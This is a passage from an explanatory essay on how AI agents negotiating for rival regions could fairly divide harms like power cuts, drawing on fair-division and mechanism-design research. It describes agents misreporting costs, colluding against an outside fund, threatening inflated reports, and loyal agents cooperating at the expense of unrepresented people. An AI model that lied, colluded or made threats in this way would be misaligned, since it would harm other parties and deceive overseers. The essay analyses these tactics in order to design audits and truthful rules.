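Brânzei and Sandomirskiy mention three ways to choose a division: take the median one, take the most equal one, or let the parties vote. A vote won't help two parties who disagree, but the other two methods give the even division here. Bogomolnaia and colleagues also suggest choosing the division with the largest product of burdens, which almost always singles out one. Here the two lopsided divisions tie, which is a good reason to avoid this method.

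Two agents have a simpler option, because the ceiling on exemptions doesn't affect them. They can treat relief from the outages as the good and maximise the product of the two regions' relief. Each region would have a burden of 4 if it took both outages alone, so the even division gives each region 3 units of relief, for a product of 9. Every other division gives less than 9, and the lopsided ones give 6.67.

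### More parties, more answers

Two parties dividing *m* harms can face up to 2*m* − 1 competitive divisions with different burdens. With more parties, the number can grow exponentially. For example, eleven parties dividing ten harms could face 1,023.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that, with three or more parties, any rule that always picks one efficient, envy-free division of harms must sometimes be discontinuous, so a tiny correction to one party's report of how bad a harm is can shift a large amount of harm. They also proved that no efficient rule can both guarantee every party a result at least as good as an equal share of every harm and ensure that no one loses when there is less harm to divide. The second result is more worrying in an emergency, because an agent whose principal would lose when the total harm shrinks has a reason to hide spare capacity.

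Bogomolnaia and colleagues end up preferring an egalitarian rule for bads. It scales each party's costs so that taking everything counts as 1, then finds the efficient division in which all the scaled burdens are equal. It has a single answer that changes smoothly with the costs. But it can leave envy among three or more parties, and parties can easily see how to game it by exaggerating the harms they expect to end up with and playing down the others. Like the competitive rule, it also gives the same division when all of one party's costs rise in proportion, a weakness the Nash rule had with a single loss.

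Computing a competitive division is a further, smaller obstacle. In November 2026, Liu, Ma and colleagues (*Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete*) and Kroer, Mehta and Nan (*The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores*) independently proved that finding an exact competitive division of chores is CLS-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Both proofs use parties that must earn different amounts, so they don't settle the case of equal budgets. Approximate answers are much easier to find, and Kroer and colleagues also give a fast exact method for a class of problems that includes every two-party case. Listing all the competitive divisions is also practical for two parties. The number of steps in Brânzei and Sandomirskiy's method grows with the fourth power of the number of harms for two parties, and with the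 48th power for ten. The main difficulty for two agents is therefore choosing among the divisions.

### Nash bargaining when everyone must take a turn

Some harms come with quotas, as when two hospitals must each cover exactly half the hours of an emergency rota, regardless of which hours each takes. Garg, Tröbst and Vazirani (2024), in *Matching Markets with Chores*, tried two natural ways of extending Nash bargaining to such cases and found that neither limits how much one party can envy another's share.

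One approach is to minimise the product of the burdens. Suppose a day shift imposes a burden of 1 on hospital A and 0 on hospital B, while a night shift imposes 100 on A and 1 on B. Giving A the night shift and B the day shift makes the product zero, the lowest possible, but A then bears 100 times the burden it would bear with B's shift. A's envy grows further if the night shift's burden on A is larger than 100.

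The other method is to maximise the product of burdens among efficient divisions. Suppose the night shift is now a burden of only 2 for A. If A takes a fraction *t* of the night shift, the product is (1 + *t*)(1 − *t*), which is largest at *t* = 0, so A works days and B works nights. B has a burden of 1 but would have none with A's shift, so its envy is infinite when measured as a ratio. The gap is only one unit, and both hospitals have a burden of 1, but no fixed bound on the ratio can hold. The quota causes this failure. Without it, maximising the product over efficient divisions gives a competitive division, which is always envy-free.

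### Paying for harms that cannot be split

If an outage must fall entirely on one region, envy is unavoidable unless something else can compensate for it. Two fairness standards are common here. As before, a division is envy-free if no party would prefer another's bundle, but the bundle now includes any payments. A division is proportional if no party bears more than its due share of the total harm, as that party values the harm. The due share is 1/*n* when *n* parties have equal obligations.

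Neither standard guarantees a sensible outcome. In *Proportional and Pareto-Optimal Allocation of Chores with Subsidy*, Garg, Sharma and Wu (2025) describe two parties dividing four tasks. Each party finds two tasks easy (a burden of 1 each) and two terrible (a burden of 100 each), and the tasks that one finds easy are the ones the other finds terrible. Giving each party one easy task and one terrible task is proportional, since each bears 101, half of its total of 202. Giving each party its two easy tasks would cut both burdens to 2.

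Researchers have worked out how much money an outside sponsor would need to pay to restore fairness. They scale costs so that no single harm costs any party more than 1, and most assume that costs add up. In *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores*, Lu, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) proved that some division can always be made envy-free by paying each party at most 1, and at most *n* − 1 in total. No smaller total works in every case. If *n* parties share *n* − 1 identical tasks that each cost 1, at least one party gets no task, and the others will envy that party unless they are paid 1 for each task they take.

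Proportionality takes less money because each party considers only its own burden, not what the others receive. With equal obligations, a total of *n*/4 is enough, and some cases need that much. With unequal obligations, Garg, Sharma and Wu showed that *n*/3 − 1/6 is enough for a division that is both proportional and efficient. For twelve parties, 11 units are enough to guarantee envy-freeness, 3 to guarantee proportionality with equal obligations, and about 3.8 with unequal ones.

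The cost of doing several tasks is not always the sum of their separate costs. A repair crew already on call for the night, for example, may handle a second fault at no extra cost. Sarkar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Envy-Free Chore Allocation with Unit Subsidies under Negative Dichotomous Valuations*, cover such cases if each extra task adds either 0 or 1 to a party's cost. A subsidy of one unit per party is still enough to make a division envy-free, but it is sometimes too small if the division must also be efficient, even with two parties.

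Rival principals may have no sponsor, but they can still use the envy-freeness results by paying equal amounts into a common fund, because taking the same sum from everyone doesn't change who envies whom. If a single outage would cost either of two regions one unit, the region that escapes it pays the other half a unit, and both end up with a burden of half a unit. The payments may be large, because the "one unit" in these bounds is the largest cost that any one harm could impose on any party. If the largest is a $10 million factory shutdown, one unit is $10 million.

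### Harms that money should not settle

If the largest harm is a death, there is no sensible number to put into these formulas. Garg, Tröbst and Vazirani note that markets for matching people to school places or donated organs rule out payments because paying would be immoral or impractical. When agents bargain over injury, a payment to South's utility may also never reach the injured patient. And poorer people will often accept less money for the same injury, so an agent looking for the cheapest deal would assign the injury to them every time.

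However, people do take dangerous jobs for higher pay, and refusing to compensate injured people only makes them worse off. A ban therefore makes most sense if it covers buying permission to injure someone but not compensating them afterwards.

Red lines create problems of their own. In another of Chaudhury and colleagues' examples, the daytime outage does 1 unit of harm to either region, the evening outage does 2 units to South, and North refuses to take any of the evening outage. North then has to earn its whole budget from the daytime outage, which pushes the daytime wage at least as high as the evening wage. At those wages South prefers the daytime outage too, so nobody takes the evening one and no competitive division exists. An overseer could assign the evening outage to South, but then South bears the harm because North refused it, and every agent learns to claim red lines. A principal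 should have to justify its red lines before the talks begin.

### Lotteries

Suppose that a single outage must fall entirely on North or South, would do the same damage in either place, and shouldn't be settled with money. Under a rule that adds up harm, assigning the outage to North is as good as tossing a coin. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind to criticise Harsanyi's weighted sum. He argued that the coin toss seems better because it gives both sides a fair chance.

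The philosopher John Broome later offered an explanation based on claims. A person has a claim to a good when it is owed to them in particular, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When equal claims compete for something indivisible, nobody can satisfy them equally, but giving each claimant an equal chance is a partial substitute. Broome also thought that a large enough gain in overall good can outweigh fairness.

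One objection is that the chance is worth nothing to the loser once the coin has landed. Another is that the argument seems to justify a second toss as well. If it was unfair to impose the outage on North without a toss, it seems unfair to impose it without another toss once North has lost the first. The best answer is that North has already had its chance. North's agent may well ask for a second toss anyway, so both sides should agree beforehand that one toss is final and that neither agent controls the coin.

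A single coin toss is a poor way to assign many tasks, because giving all ten to the loser is envy-free before the toss but very unfair afterwards. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Mixed Goods and Chores* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a lottery in which every possible result is nearly fair, so that removing a single task from a party's load would end its envy. *Revisiting EFX and fPO Allocations for Binary Chores* (2026) shows how to compute such a lottery efficiently when each task places a burden of either 0 or 1 on each party and the parties have equal obligations. If their obligations differ, it can be impossible to be fair both before and after the draw, even for two parties with identical burdens. North and South could easily be such a case, since one is twice the size of the other.

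### Should the numbers count?

The choice is harder when more people could die on one side than on the other. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined a supply of a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin to decide. He argued that each of the five stands to lose the same thing as the one, and that losses to separate people don't add up to a bigger loss for anyone.

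Derek Parfit replied that we give each person equal weight by counting people, which is why more people count for more. T. M. Scanlon's reply, which builds on work by Frances Kamm, starts with one person on each side, where a coin toss is fair. If a second person is added to one side and we still toss the coin, that person can complain that their life made no difference to the decision.

A weighted lottery avoids that complaint by giving each side a chance in proportion to its numbers. The one person would survive with a probability of 1/6, but the five would die whenever that happened, so average deaths per emergency would rise from 1 to 1.67.

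Another argument for saving the larger group is that everyone should agree to it in advance. If six people don't know which of them will be the one, saving the five gives each a 5/6 chance of survival, compared with 72% under the weighted lottery and 50% under the coin toss, so all six should prefer it. This looks decisive for agents that negotiate before an emergency, with one important exception. South is the smaller region, and its residents may already know that they will usually be in the smaller group. Always saving the larger group could then leave them carrying the risk permanently. It seems reasonable to save the larger group when the numbers are far apart and to use lotteries when they are equal or close.

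### Two cars choosing together

*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) reports a German rule from 2017 under which a self-driving car that must either kill a person or damage property has to damage the property, however much property is at stake. Applied to bargaining agents, the rule would forbid any deal in which one side accepts a death in return for money or savings.

A rule that puts life before property is easy to follow when a death is certain. But almost any power cut slightly raises someone's risk of dying, and if every such risk outranked all property, businesses' losses from an outage would never count. An overseer would need to set a threshold, such as a foreseeable threat to an identifiable group like patients on ventilators. Agents would have to protect life first when a risk met that threshold, and could bargain otherwise.

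Ranking life above property also doesn't settle a choice between lives. For such choices, Naumov and Yew define the cost of an action as the number of people it is guaranteed to kill above the unavoidable minimum. If a car's four options would kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, their costs are 0, 4, 0 and 2, and the car must choose one of the two options with zero cost. This definition measures avoidable harm in deaths and assumes that the number of deaths matters morally, which Taurek would reject. It also has a serious gap, because an action that will probably kill ten people but isn't guaranteed to kill anyone is counted as causing no deaths.

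In the paper's main example, two cars are heading for four pedestrians and cannot stop. Each car can go left, go straight, or turn right into a bus. If both go left or both go straight, the pedestrians die. If one goes left and the other straight, the cars collide and their passengers die. Turning right kills the car's own passengers and some people on the bus.

Suppose each car carries one passenger. Cars that choose separately may both go left and kill four people. By choosing together, they can limit the deaths to two, but those two are their own passengers. Minimising deaths therefore requires each car to act against its passenger.

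In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager suggested the opposite priority, saving the people in the car first. The company later withdrew the suggestion, saying that German law does not permit a decision in favour of one person and against another. Naumov and Yew use the suggestion to show that it matters whether a limit applies to each car or to the pair. If the limit applies to each car separately, it rules out turning into a bus, which is certain to kill the car's passengers. It doesn't rule out going left, because whether that causes a collision depends on the other car, so a head-on collision remains possible. If the limit applies to the cars' joint decision, it rules out the collision too, and the pedestrians die whichever permitted option the cars choose.

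Like the third town in the power cut, the pedestrians have no agent, so two perfectly loyal agents can cooperate at their expense. If the cars' only instruction is to protect their passengers, better coordination between them makes this worse. An overseer who wants fewer deaths has to limit the cars' joint decision with a rule that covers everyone the decision could kill.

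## Getting each agent to report its costs truthfully

All these rules require information about each region, such as what a lost megawatt costs it or which outage it would rather avoid. So far, both agents have had this information about both regions. Now suppose only North knows that its cost is $2,000 per megawatt.

Under the rule that equalizes the regions' financial losses relative to normal supply, North should take 42.9 MW of the 60 MW cut. If its agent reports $5,000 instead, the two regions look identical and North takes only 30 MW. The lie saves North about $25,700 and costs South another $64,300, so it adds $38,600 to the total harm. South's agent could respond by claiming $9,000, which would push North's cut back up to 38.6 MW. The split then depends on which agent exaggerates more, and a truthful agent's region takes more than its share of the cut.

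Side payments can instead tempt an agent to understate its costs. When South paid North $135,000 to take the whole cut, most of that sum depended on how badly South seemed to need the deal. South would have paid $50,000 less if it had claimed a cost of $3,000 per megawatt, and North would have received $10,000 more if it had claimed $4,000. If both agents tell these lies, South looks cheaper to cut, so they take 50 MW from South and 10 MW from North. The true cost of that split is $270,000, when $120,000 was possible.

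Without payments, the Nash rule ignores the cost of a megawatt, so nobody gains by lying about it. But a party can still gain by lying about which of two harms is worse. In the two-outage example, the daytime outage was a burden of 1 for North and 3 for South, and the evening outage was the reverse. Maximising the product of the regions' relief, as the Nash rule does, gave each region the outage that burdened it less. If North claims that the daytime outage is twice as bad for it as the evening one, South has to take a quarter of the daytime outage as well as the whole evening one. North's true burden falls from 1 to 0.75, and South's rises from 1 to 1.75. Aziz and Brown (2020), in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, proved that parties can manipulate the Nash rule even when they report only a yes or no for each item.

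### The revelation principle

Agents can negotiate in too many ways to check each one for lies, but the revelation principle makes this unnecessary. It applies to any procedure in equilibrium, meaning that every party is playing its best strategy given how the others play. For any such procedure, there is another with the same outcomes in which the parties simply report their private information and honesty is an equilibrium. According to the Nobel Prize's *Mechanism design theory*, it is therefore enough to study these simpler procedures.

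*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains why a mediator can get an agent to report its costs truthfully. Suppose North's best strategy in a negotiation is to ask for $3,800 per megawatt when its true cost is $2,000. A mediator could ask North for its true cost in confidence, work out that North would have asked for $3,800, and submit that figure for it. North has no reason to lie to the mediator, because the mediator already asks for the amount that serves North best.

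Under the principle, a party that would have profited from its private information by haggling must profit just as much from reporting honestly. The principle also depends on a mediator that keeps the reports confidential and uses them only for the current deal. If North's honest report today could weaken its position in the next shortage, North has a reason to lie.

### Paying each party for its effect on the other

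William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed payments that make honesty the best policy whatever the other party reports. Suppose the operator announces that each region will lose 30 MW if the talks fail. It then asks for both costs, chooses the plan with the lowest reported total, and settles up as follows:

- North receives whatever the change from 30/30 saves South, according to South's report.
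- South pays whatever the change costs North, according to North's report.

If both agents report honestly, North takes the whole 60 MW cut. This spares South a 30 MW cut that would have cost it $150,000, so North receives $150,000. North's extra 30 MW costs it $60,000, so South pays $60,000.

To see why North can't gain by lying, let *x* be its cut in megawatts and count in thousands of dollars. North loses 2*x* and receives 5(*x* − 30), so its final position is

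5(*x* − 30) − 2*x* = 150 − [2*x* + 5(60 − *x*)].

The expression in square brackets is the two regions' total loss. North therefore does best under the plan with the lowest total, and an honest report leads the operator to choose that plan. North's report affects its payment only by changing the plan.

| North's reported cost per MW | Cut from North / South | North's final position | South's payment |
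|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (true) | 60 / 0 MW | $30,000 gain | pays $60,000 |
| $4,000 | 60 / 0 MW | $30,000 gain | pays $120,000 |
| $6,000 | 10 / 50 MW | $120,000 loss | receives $120,000 |

In the middle row, North gains nothing by falsely claiming $4,000, but the lie doubles South's bill. If North's agent knows South's true cost, it can threaten to claim $4,999 unless South does it a favour, and carrying out the threat would cost North nothing.

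The larger problem is that the operator pays out $150,000 and collects only $60,000. The $90,000 shortfall equals the harm avoided by moving from 30/30 to 60/0. It arises because each of the two regions ends up $90,000 better off than at the fallback, while the move saves only $90,000 in total. *Incentive Based Decentralization* notes that payments of this type usually leave a deficit or surplus for an outsider to absorb.

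The operator could charge fees to cover the gap. The University of Lübeck's *Mechanism Design* gives a general formula in which a party's payment may include any amount that does not depend on its own report. A fixed fee of $45,000 each would be enough here. But the operator would have to set the fee without knowing the true costs. If those costs turned out to be close together, the saving would be small, and a region might prefer the fallback to paying the fee.

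An outside fund also gives the agents a reason to collude. If South claims a cost of $50,000 per megawatt, the payment to North rises to $1.5 million while South's bill stays at $60,000, and the two can share the difference. Whoever provides the fund should at least cap the costs the agents may report.

### Why honest, voluntary and self-funded exchange can be impossible

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that in some cases no design can solve the funding problem. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller of one indivisible object. To apply it to the power cut, suppose that either region can take the whole 60 MW and that South will take it all if the talks fail. South then wants to buy an exemption, and North can sell it one by taking the cut instead.

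The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each party knows its own cost but not the other's, and the two costs are statistically independent.
- Each cost can lie anywhere in a known range, and the two ranges overlap.
- The parties care only about their average result in money.
- Each party, knowing its own cost, must expect to do at least as well as at the fallback.
- Nobody outside the deal pays a subsidy.

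Under these conditions, no procedure ensures that the parties trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The revelation principle extends this result to every form of haggling in which both sides play their best strategies.

The proof adds up the profits needed to make honest reporting worthwhile for both regions. Suppose each region's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000 per megawatt, so the whole cut costs between $0 and $600,000. If North's cost is low, it could pretend that its cost is higher, so it must earn at least as much by being honest. The same applies at each step up the range, so the profit a seller must receive accumulates as its cost falls from the top of the range. If every worthwhile exchange goes ahead, these profits average $100,000 for North. South could similarly gain by understating its cost, so it needs another $100,000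 on average. The exchanges save only $100,000 on average, so an outsider would have to provide the other $100,000.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals must fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when costs are spread evenly like this, the best possible procedure completes a deal only if South's cost exceeds North's by at least $2,500 per megawatt. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a simple game that reaches this limit. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

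In that game, North's best strategy at a cost of $2,000 is to ask for about $3,833. South's best strategy at a cost of $5,000 is to offer $4,167, so they settle at $4,000. If South's cost were $4,000, however, it would offer only $3,500 and the talks would fail, even though a deal would have avoided $120,000 of harm. On average, the agents capture 84% of the possible savings but miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, mostly those with less at stake. Two competent agents could therefore fail to agree because hard bargaining is the best strategy for each.

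The assumptions also suggest some ways around the problem. If everyone knows that South loses at least $4,000 per megawatt and North at most $3,000, a fixed price of $3,500 always works because the ranges don't overlap. An overseer then needs only rough cost estimates. A fixed price can also work when only a few costs are possible. If North's cost is either $1,000 or $4,000 and South's is either $0 or $3,000, a price of $2,000 secures every worthwhile exchange.

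The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* cites work by Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showing that the result depends on how the parties' information is related, and work by McAfee showing that it can fail when quantities are continuous. Megawatts are continuous, but this doesn't help North and South while each side's cost per megawatt is constant, because moving half the cut is then equivalent to a 50% chance of moving all of it.

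*Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists many studies in which trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. In one case, with evenly spread values, six traders on each side captured 99.3% of the possible gains from trade.

### Choosing a fallback that makes honesty easier

The fallback in the last example gave North the entire exemption, so North could only sell. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, studied what happens when the parties start with shares of what is in dispute. In one of their examples, several towns need a hazardous-waste dump and must decide which town will host it and how much the others will pay.

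Efficient exchange without a subsidy is still impossible if one party owns everything, but it is always possible if all the parties own equal shares. Both results assume that the parties' values are private and independent but come from the same probability distribution.

Equal shares work because no party can be sure whether it will buy or sell. A region that knows it will sell wants to exaggerate its cost, and one that knows it will buy wants to understate it. At a 30/30 fallback, each region owns half of the exemption and may end up buying the other half or selling its own. If North exaggerates, it may have to buy the other half for more than that half is worth to it. The regions therefore need a smaller reward to report honestly, and the savings can cover it.

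A simple auction is enough at this fallback. Each region submits a sealed bid for the whole exemption, the higher bidder wins, and the winner pays the loser half of the average bid. If costs range from $0 to $10,000 per megawatt, North's best bid is $3,000 and South's is $5,000. The average is $4,000, or $240,000 for 60 MW, so South pays North $120,000. North breaks even on the emergency, South loses $120,000, and no outside party pays. North exaggerated its cost, but both regions used the same bidding strategy, so the region with the higher cost still won.

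Shares can be unequal, within limits. For two parties with evenly spread costs, the simple auction works as long as neither owns more than 57.7% of the exemption, which allows fallback cuts as uneven as 34.6 and 25.4 MW. A more elaborate bidding game works up to 79%, or roughly 47 and 13 MW. The proportional rule's 40/20 fallback is therefore too uneven for the simple auction but not for the bidding game, and the equal-awards rule's 55/5 fallback is too uneven for both.

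The elaborate game has its own drawbacks. Losing bidders may have to pay, the parties can collude more easily, and the designer must know the distribution of costs to set the payments that compensate the larger shareholder. Cramton and colleagues preferred a game that does not depend on the distribution, but the simple auction meets that condition only when shares are close to equal.

This gives an overseer a reason to choose a fairly balanced fallback, though other reasons may count against it. A 30/30 cut takes 60% of South's normal supply and only 30% of North's, so South could fairly object that it loses a larger share just to keep both agents honest. The case for equal shares is also weaker if everyone expects South's costs to be higher, because North then knows that it will probably be the seller. If the expected difference in costs is large enough, a fixed price would be simpler.

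Regions short of cash may be unable to buy an exemption even when they need it most. In *Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents*, Pommey found that efficient exchange is more likely to be feasible when parties with less cash start with larger shares. For a power cut, this means giving the poorer region more protection in the fallback.

The same theory implies that agents should bargain before a coin toss when money is an acceptable way to settle the matter. If an outage can't be split, announcing that a coin will decide which region bears it gives each region half of the exemption in advance, and they can bid for the rest. After the toss, one region owns the whole exemption, and the obstacle described by the theorem returns.

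### Honesty that pays on average

*Incentives and Incomplete Information*, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, shows that the budget problem disappears if honesty only has to be the best policy on average, subject to a condition on the parties' beliefs. The paper's expected-externality mechanism pays each party for the average effect of its report on the others, and the others fund the payment.

In the same example, suppose either region can take the whole cut. If North reports $2,000, the operator expects to spare South $288,000 on average, counting cases where South's cost is below $2,000 as zero. South therefore owes North $288,000. By the same calculation, South's report of $5,000 earns it $225,000 from North. North takes the cut, and South pays it a net $63,000. The payments sum to zero whatever the agents report.

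North pays $120,000 for the cut and gets only $63,000 back, a net loss of $57,000. With a 30/30 fallback, it would have lost $60,000 anyway, so joining leaves it $3,000 better off. If South would have taken the whole cut in the fallback, North loses the full $57,000 by joining. Before knowing South's report, North would have expected to lose $8,000 on average, so it would refuse to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite identify this as the mechanism's weakness.

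The guarantee of honesty is also weaker. North does best by telling the truth only if it expects South to be honest and knows no more about South's cost than the operator assumed. Suppose South's agent reveals South's figure of $5,000 before North reports. North can then claim $5,001, avoid the cut while paying almost nothing, and leave South with a loss of $300,000. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, the same lie would hurt North. Agents often disclosed their principals' limits in Liu's tests, so sealed, simultaneous reports are essential here.

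### Truthful rules without money

If the agents can't use money and have only one harm to share, a rule must ignore their reported costs to keep those reports truthful. North always wants a smaller cut, whether a megawatt costs it $2,000 or $5,000, so if its report can change the split, it will report whatever gets it the smallest cut. The Texas formula ignores costs, which is wasteful but leaves the operators no reason to lie about them.

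When the harms are of different kinds, the parties can at least reveal which ones they mind less. Letting one party cut and the other choose isn't truthful, because a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can exploit them. For two parties, Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong (2018), in *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal*, instead treat the harm as a good, divide it with a truthful rule for goods, and then swap the two shares. Because each party ends up with the other's share, it minimises its own harm by maximising what it receives before the swap, and the rule for goods already makes honesty the best way to do that.

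Suppose the regions must divide a 12-hour outage. Only the first six hours hurt North, but all 12 hurt South. North's agent starts with the first hour and South's with the last, and each claims harmful hours at the same speed, skipping any that it reports as harmless. They meet in the middle and then swap claims, so North takes the last six hours, which do it no harm, and South takes the first six. If South falsely reports that the last six hours are harmless, it ends up with nine hours instead of six.

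For such simple preferences, where each hour either hurts a party or doesn't, the method is truthful, envy-free and efficient. But the division of harm depends on the starting positions. If South starts at the beginning and North at the end, each suffers three harmful hours, instead of six for South and none for North. Bei and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule that must allocate all of a good can be truthful and envy-free while treating the two parties identically. A coin toss would be a sensible way to decide who starts where.

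Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) showed in *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* that swapping preserves truthfulness for indivisible tasks with two parties, whatever costs the parties attach to each task. With up to four tasks, a truthful rule can also ensure that removing one task from a party's load would end its envy. With five or more, no truthful rule can guarantee this. For divisible harms and more than two parties, the method spreads each party's initial share equally among the others. This preserves truthfulness and freedom from envy but may not preserve efficiency.

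Ensuring honest reports can make the outcome proportionally much worse when dividing harms than when dividing goods. Suppose two parties must divide two tasks. The first task is a burden of 1 to party A and 99 to party B, and the second is the reverse. Splitting both tasks equally gives neither party a reason to lie, because the split ignores their reports, but it creates a total burden of 100 when 2 was possible. If the same numbers were benefits, an equal split would yield 100 out of a possible 198.

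When two parties divide goods, an equal split always achieves at least half of the best total. Li and colleagues proved that when two parties divide harms, no truthful rule that responds smoothly to the reports can keep the total burden within a fixed multiple of the minimum. The proof uses a growing number of harms, so such a limit may still be possible when there are only a few. For example, two regions dividing two outages could each choose one to take. If they choose different outages, each takes its choice, and if they choose the same one, they split both equally. When each region's burden from the two outages together is scaled to 1, the total burden under this rule is never more than twice the minimum.

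Assigning tasks by lottery makes stronger guarantees possible. If each party finds every task either light or heavy, with the same two burden levels for everyone, Li and colleagues offer a lottery that is truthful, efficient and envy-free before the draw. After the draw, removing one task would end any party's envy of another. For more general burdens, *Truthful-in-Expectation MMS Allocations for Chores* (2026) gives a lottery in which honesty minimises a party's average burden. Each party's fairness benchmark is the heaviest bundle it would face if it divided the tasks into as many bundles as there are parties, making the heaviest as light as possible. With 19 or more parties, nobody ends up with more than 1.97 times their benchmark. This guarantee doesn't limit the total burden, which may still be far above the minimum.

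### Audits and penalties

An overseer can also keep a rule that invites lies and make the lies too risky. Let *g* be what a party gains by lying, *p* the chance that an audit catches the lie, and *F* everything the party must pay if caught, including repayment of the gain. If the party cares only about its average result, lying doesn't pay when

*p* × *F* > *g*.

North gained $25,700 by reporting $5,000 instead of $2,000. If an audit would catch this lie half the time, a penalty above $51,400 is enough to deter it. If the chance is only 10%, the penalty must exceed $257,000. Making North compensate South for the extra $64,300 South lost would deter the lie only if the chance of detection were above 40%.

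A flat penalty that deters this lie could still leave a bigger one profitable. If North claimed $20,000 per megawatt, its cut would fall to 12 MW and it would gain $61,700. The penalty should therefore grow with the exaggeration. Under the equal-loss rule, North's cut is

60 × *s* / (*r* + *s*),

where *r* is North's reported cost and *s* is South's. Near the truth, each extra $1,000 per megawatt that a region claims saves it at most $15,000, whatever the true costs, and further exaggeration saves less. An expected penalty of $15,000 for every $1,000 of exaggeration is therefore enough to remove the gain from lying for both regions. With a 10% chance of detection, the actual penalty would be $150,000 per $1,000, or $450,000 for North's lie.

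These sums assume that audits never punish an honest party, which is optimistic when the cost of an outage is so hard to estimate. If an audit catches a liar with probability *p* but wrongly penalises an honest party with probability *q*, the condition becomes

(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *g*.

With *p* at 30% and *q* at 10%, the penalty for North's lie must exceed $128,600, and an honest North would expect to pay about $12,900 in undeserved penalties. It might reasonably prefer a rule that doesn't require it to report its costs. Allowing a margin of error would protect honest parties but also permit small lies. A heavy penalty also won't deter a party that can't pay it.

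Some reports can be checked against other parties' information. In Clinton and colleagues' data-sharing model, a party could submit invented data if the mechanism only counted contributions, so the mechanism compares each party's data with what the others submit. To have enough data for the comparison, it sometimes requires parties with high costs to collect more than they would under the lowest-cost plan, which raises the total cost. Honesty is a party's best strategy only if the others are honest, and Clinton and colleagues proved that no efficient mechanism in their setting can give a stronger guarantee.

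This approach suits facts that several parties can observe, such as how long a shortage is likely to last. It is much less useful for North's cost per megawatt, because South has no independent measurement of what an outage does to North's factories. An auditor would need North's own records, such as production logs and past outage claims, to check that figure.

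## Threats, binding commitments and broken agreements

Honest reports don't guarantee a deal. North and South could know each other's costs exactly and still end up at the fallback, because each agent has committed to a demand the other won't meet, or because neither trusts the other to keep an agreement. An agent can also make failure worse for the other side before the talks begin, which shifts the split even when the talks succeed.

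### Committing to a demand

A negotiator can gain power by giving up freedom of choice. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling's argument reappears in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

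North's agent could bind itself to accept a cut of at most 15 MW. South can then take the other 45 MW and lose $225,000, or refuse and lose $250,000, so it does better to give in. South's agent could make the same commitment, and North would then do better to give in and lose $90,000 than to refuse and lose $100,000. But if both agents bind themselves, together they accept only 30 of the 60 MW and the talks fail.

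| Who insists on 15 MW | Cut from North / South | North's loss | South's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 / 30 MW | $60,000 | $150,000 | $210,000 |
| Only North | 15 / 45 MW | $30,000 | $225,000 | $255,000 |
| Only South | 45 / 15 MW | $90,000 | $75,000 | $165,000 |
| Both | 50 / 50 MW | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |

Game theorists call this structure Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve.

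Bad timing can leave both sides committed to incompatible demands. In one of Schelling's examples, negotiators bargain by post and a signed letter binds its writer, so each may commit before the other's letter arrives. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes an AI version in which two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something before either can verify what the other has done.

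Commitments to reasonable-sounding principles can clash just as badly. Schelling noted that a commitment is usually more convincing if it rests on a principle instead of an arbitrary number, and there are many principles for dividing losses. North's agent could stake its reputation on equal cuts, under which North would lose 30 MW, and South's agent could do the same for proportional cuts, under which South would lose 20 MW. Together these commitments would leave 10 MW uncovered, and both regions would go to the fallback.

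Few commitments are absolute. In a 1982 model by the economist Vincent Crawford, each side can back down from its demand at a cost that only it knows. Crawford showed that when high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk that bargaining fails, according to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011).

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent that insists on 15 MW has a 20% chance of being unable to back down. An agent that can back down gives way to one that can't, and two agents that can both back down settle at 30 MW each. Insisting lowers North's average loss from $60,000 to $54,000 if South doesn't insist, and from $66,000 to $61,600 if South does. The same is true for South, so both insist, and in 4% of talks neither can back down and the talks collapse. Insisting against an opponent that also insists would raise an agent's average loss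 only if the chance of being unable to back down were above 75%.

A contract can be a weaker commitment than it looks. Suppose North's utility agrees to pay an outside firm $100,000 if the utility accepts more than 15 MW. South can offer the firm a small sum to release North, and point out that the firm will get nothing if South gives in. Schelling concluded that such a contract mostly moves the negotiation to a third party, so it works best when the third party is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating.

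Announcing a firm position achieves little, because an agent that would give in has reason to make the same announcement. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives the example of July 1914, when Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate threats against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they expected Russia to bluster. A side that wants to be believed may therefore have to accept a loss or risk that a bluffer would avoid, and doing so can make negotiations more likely to break down.

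### Sending a tougher agent

A principal can also commit itself through its choice of agent. In Schelling's account, the agent may have visible instructions that nobody can change in time, or incentives of its own. A motor insurer, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

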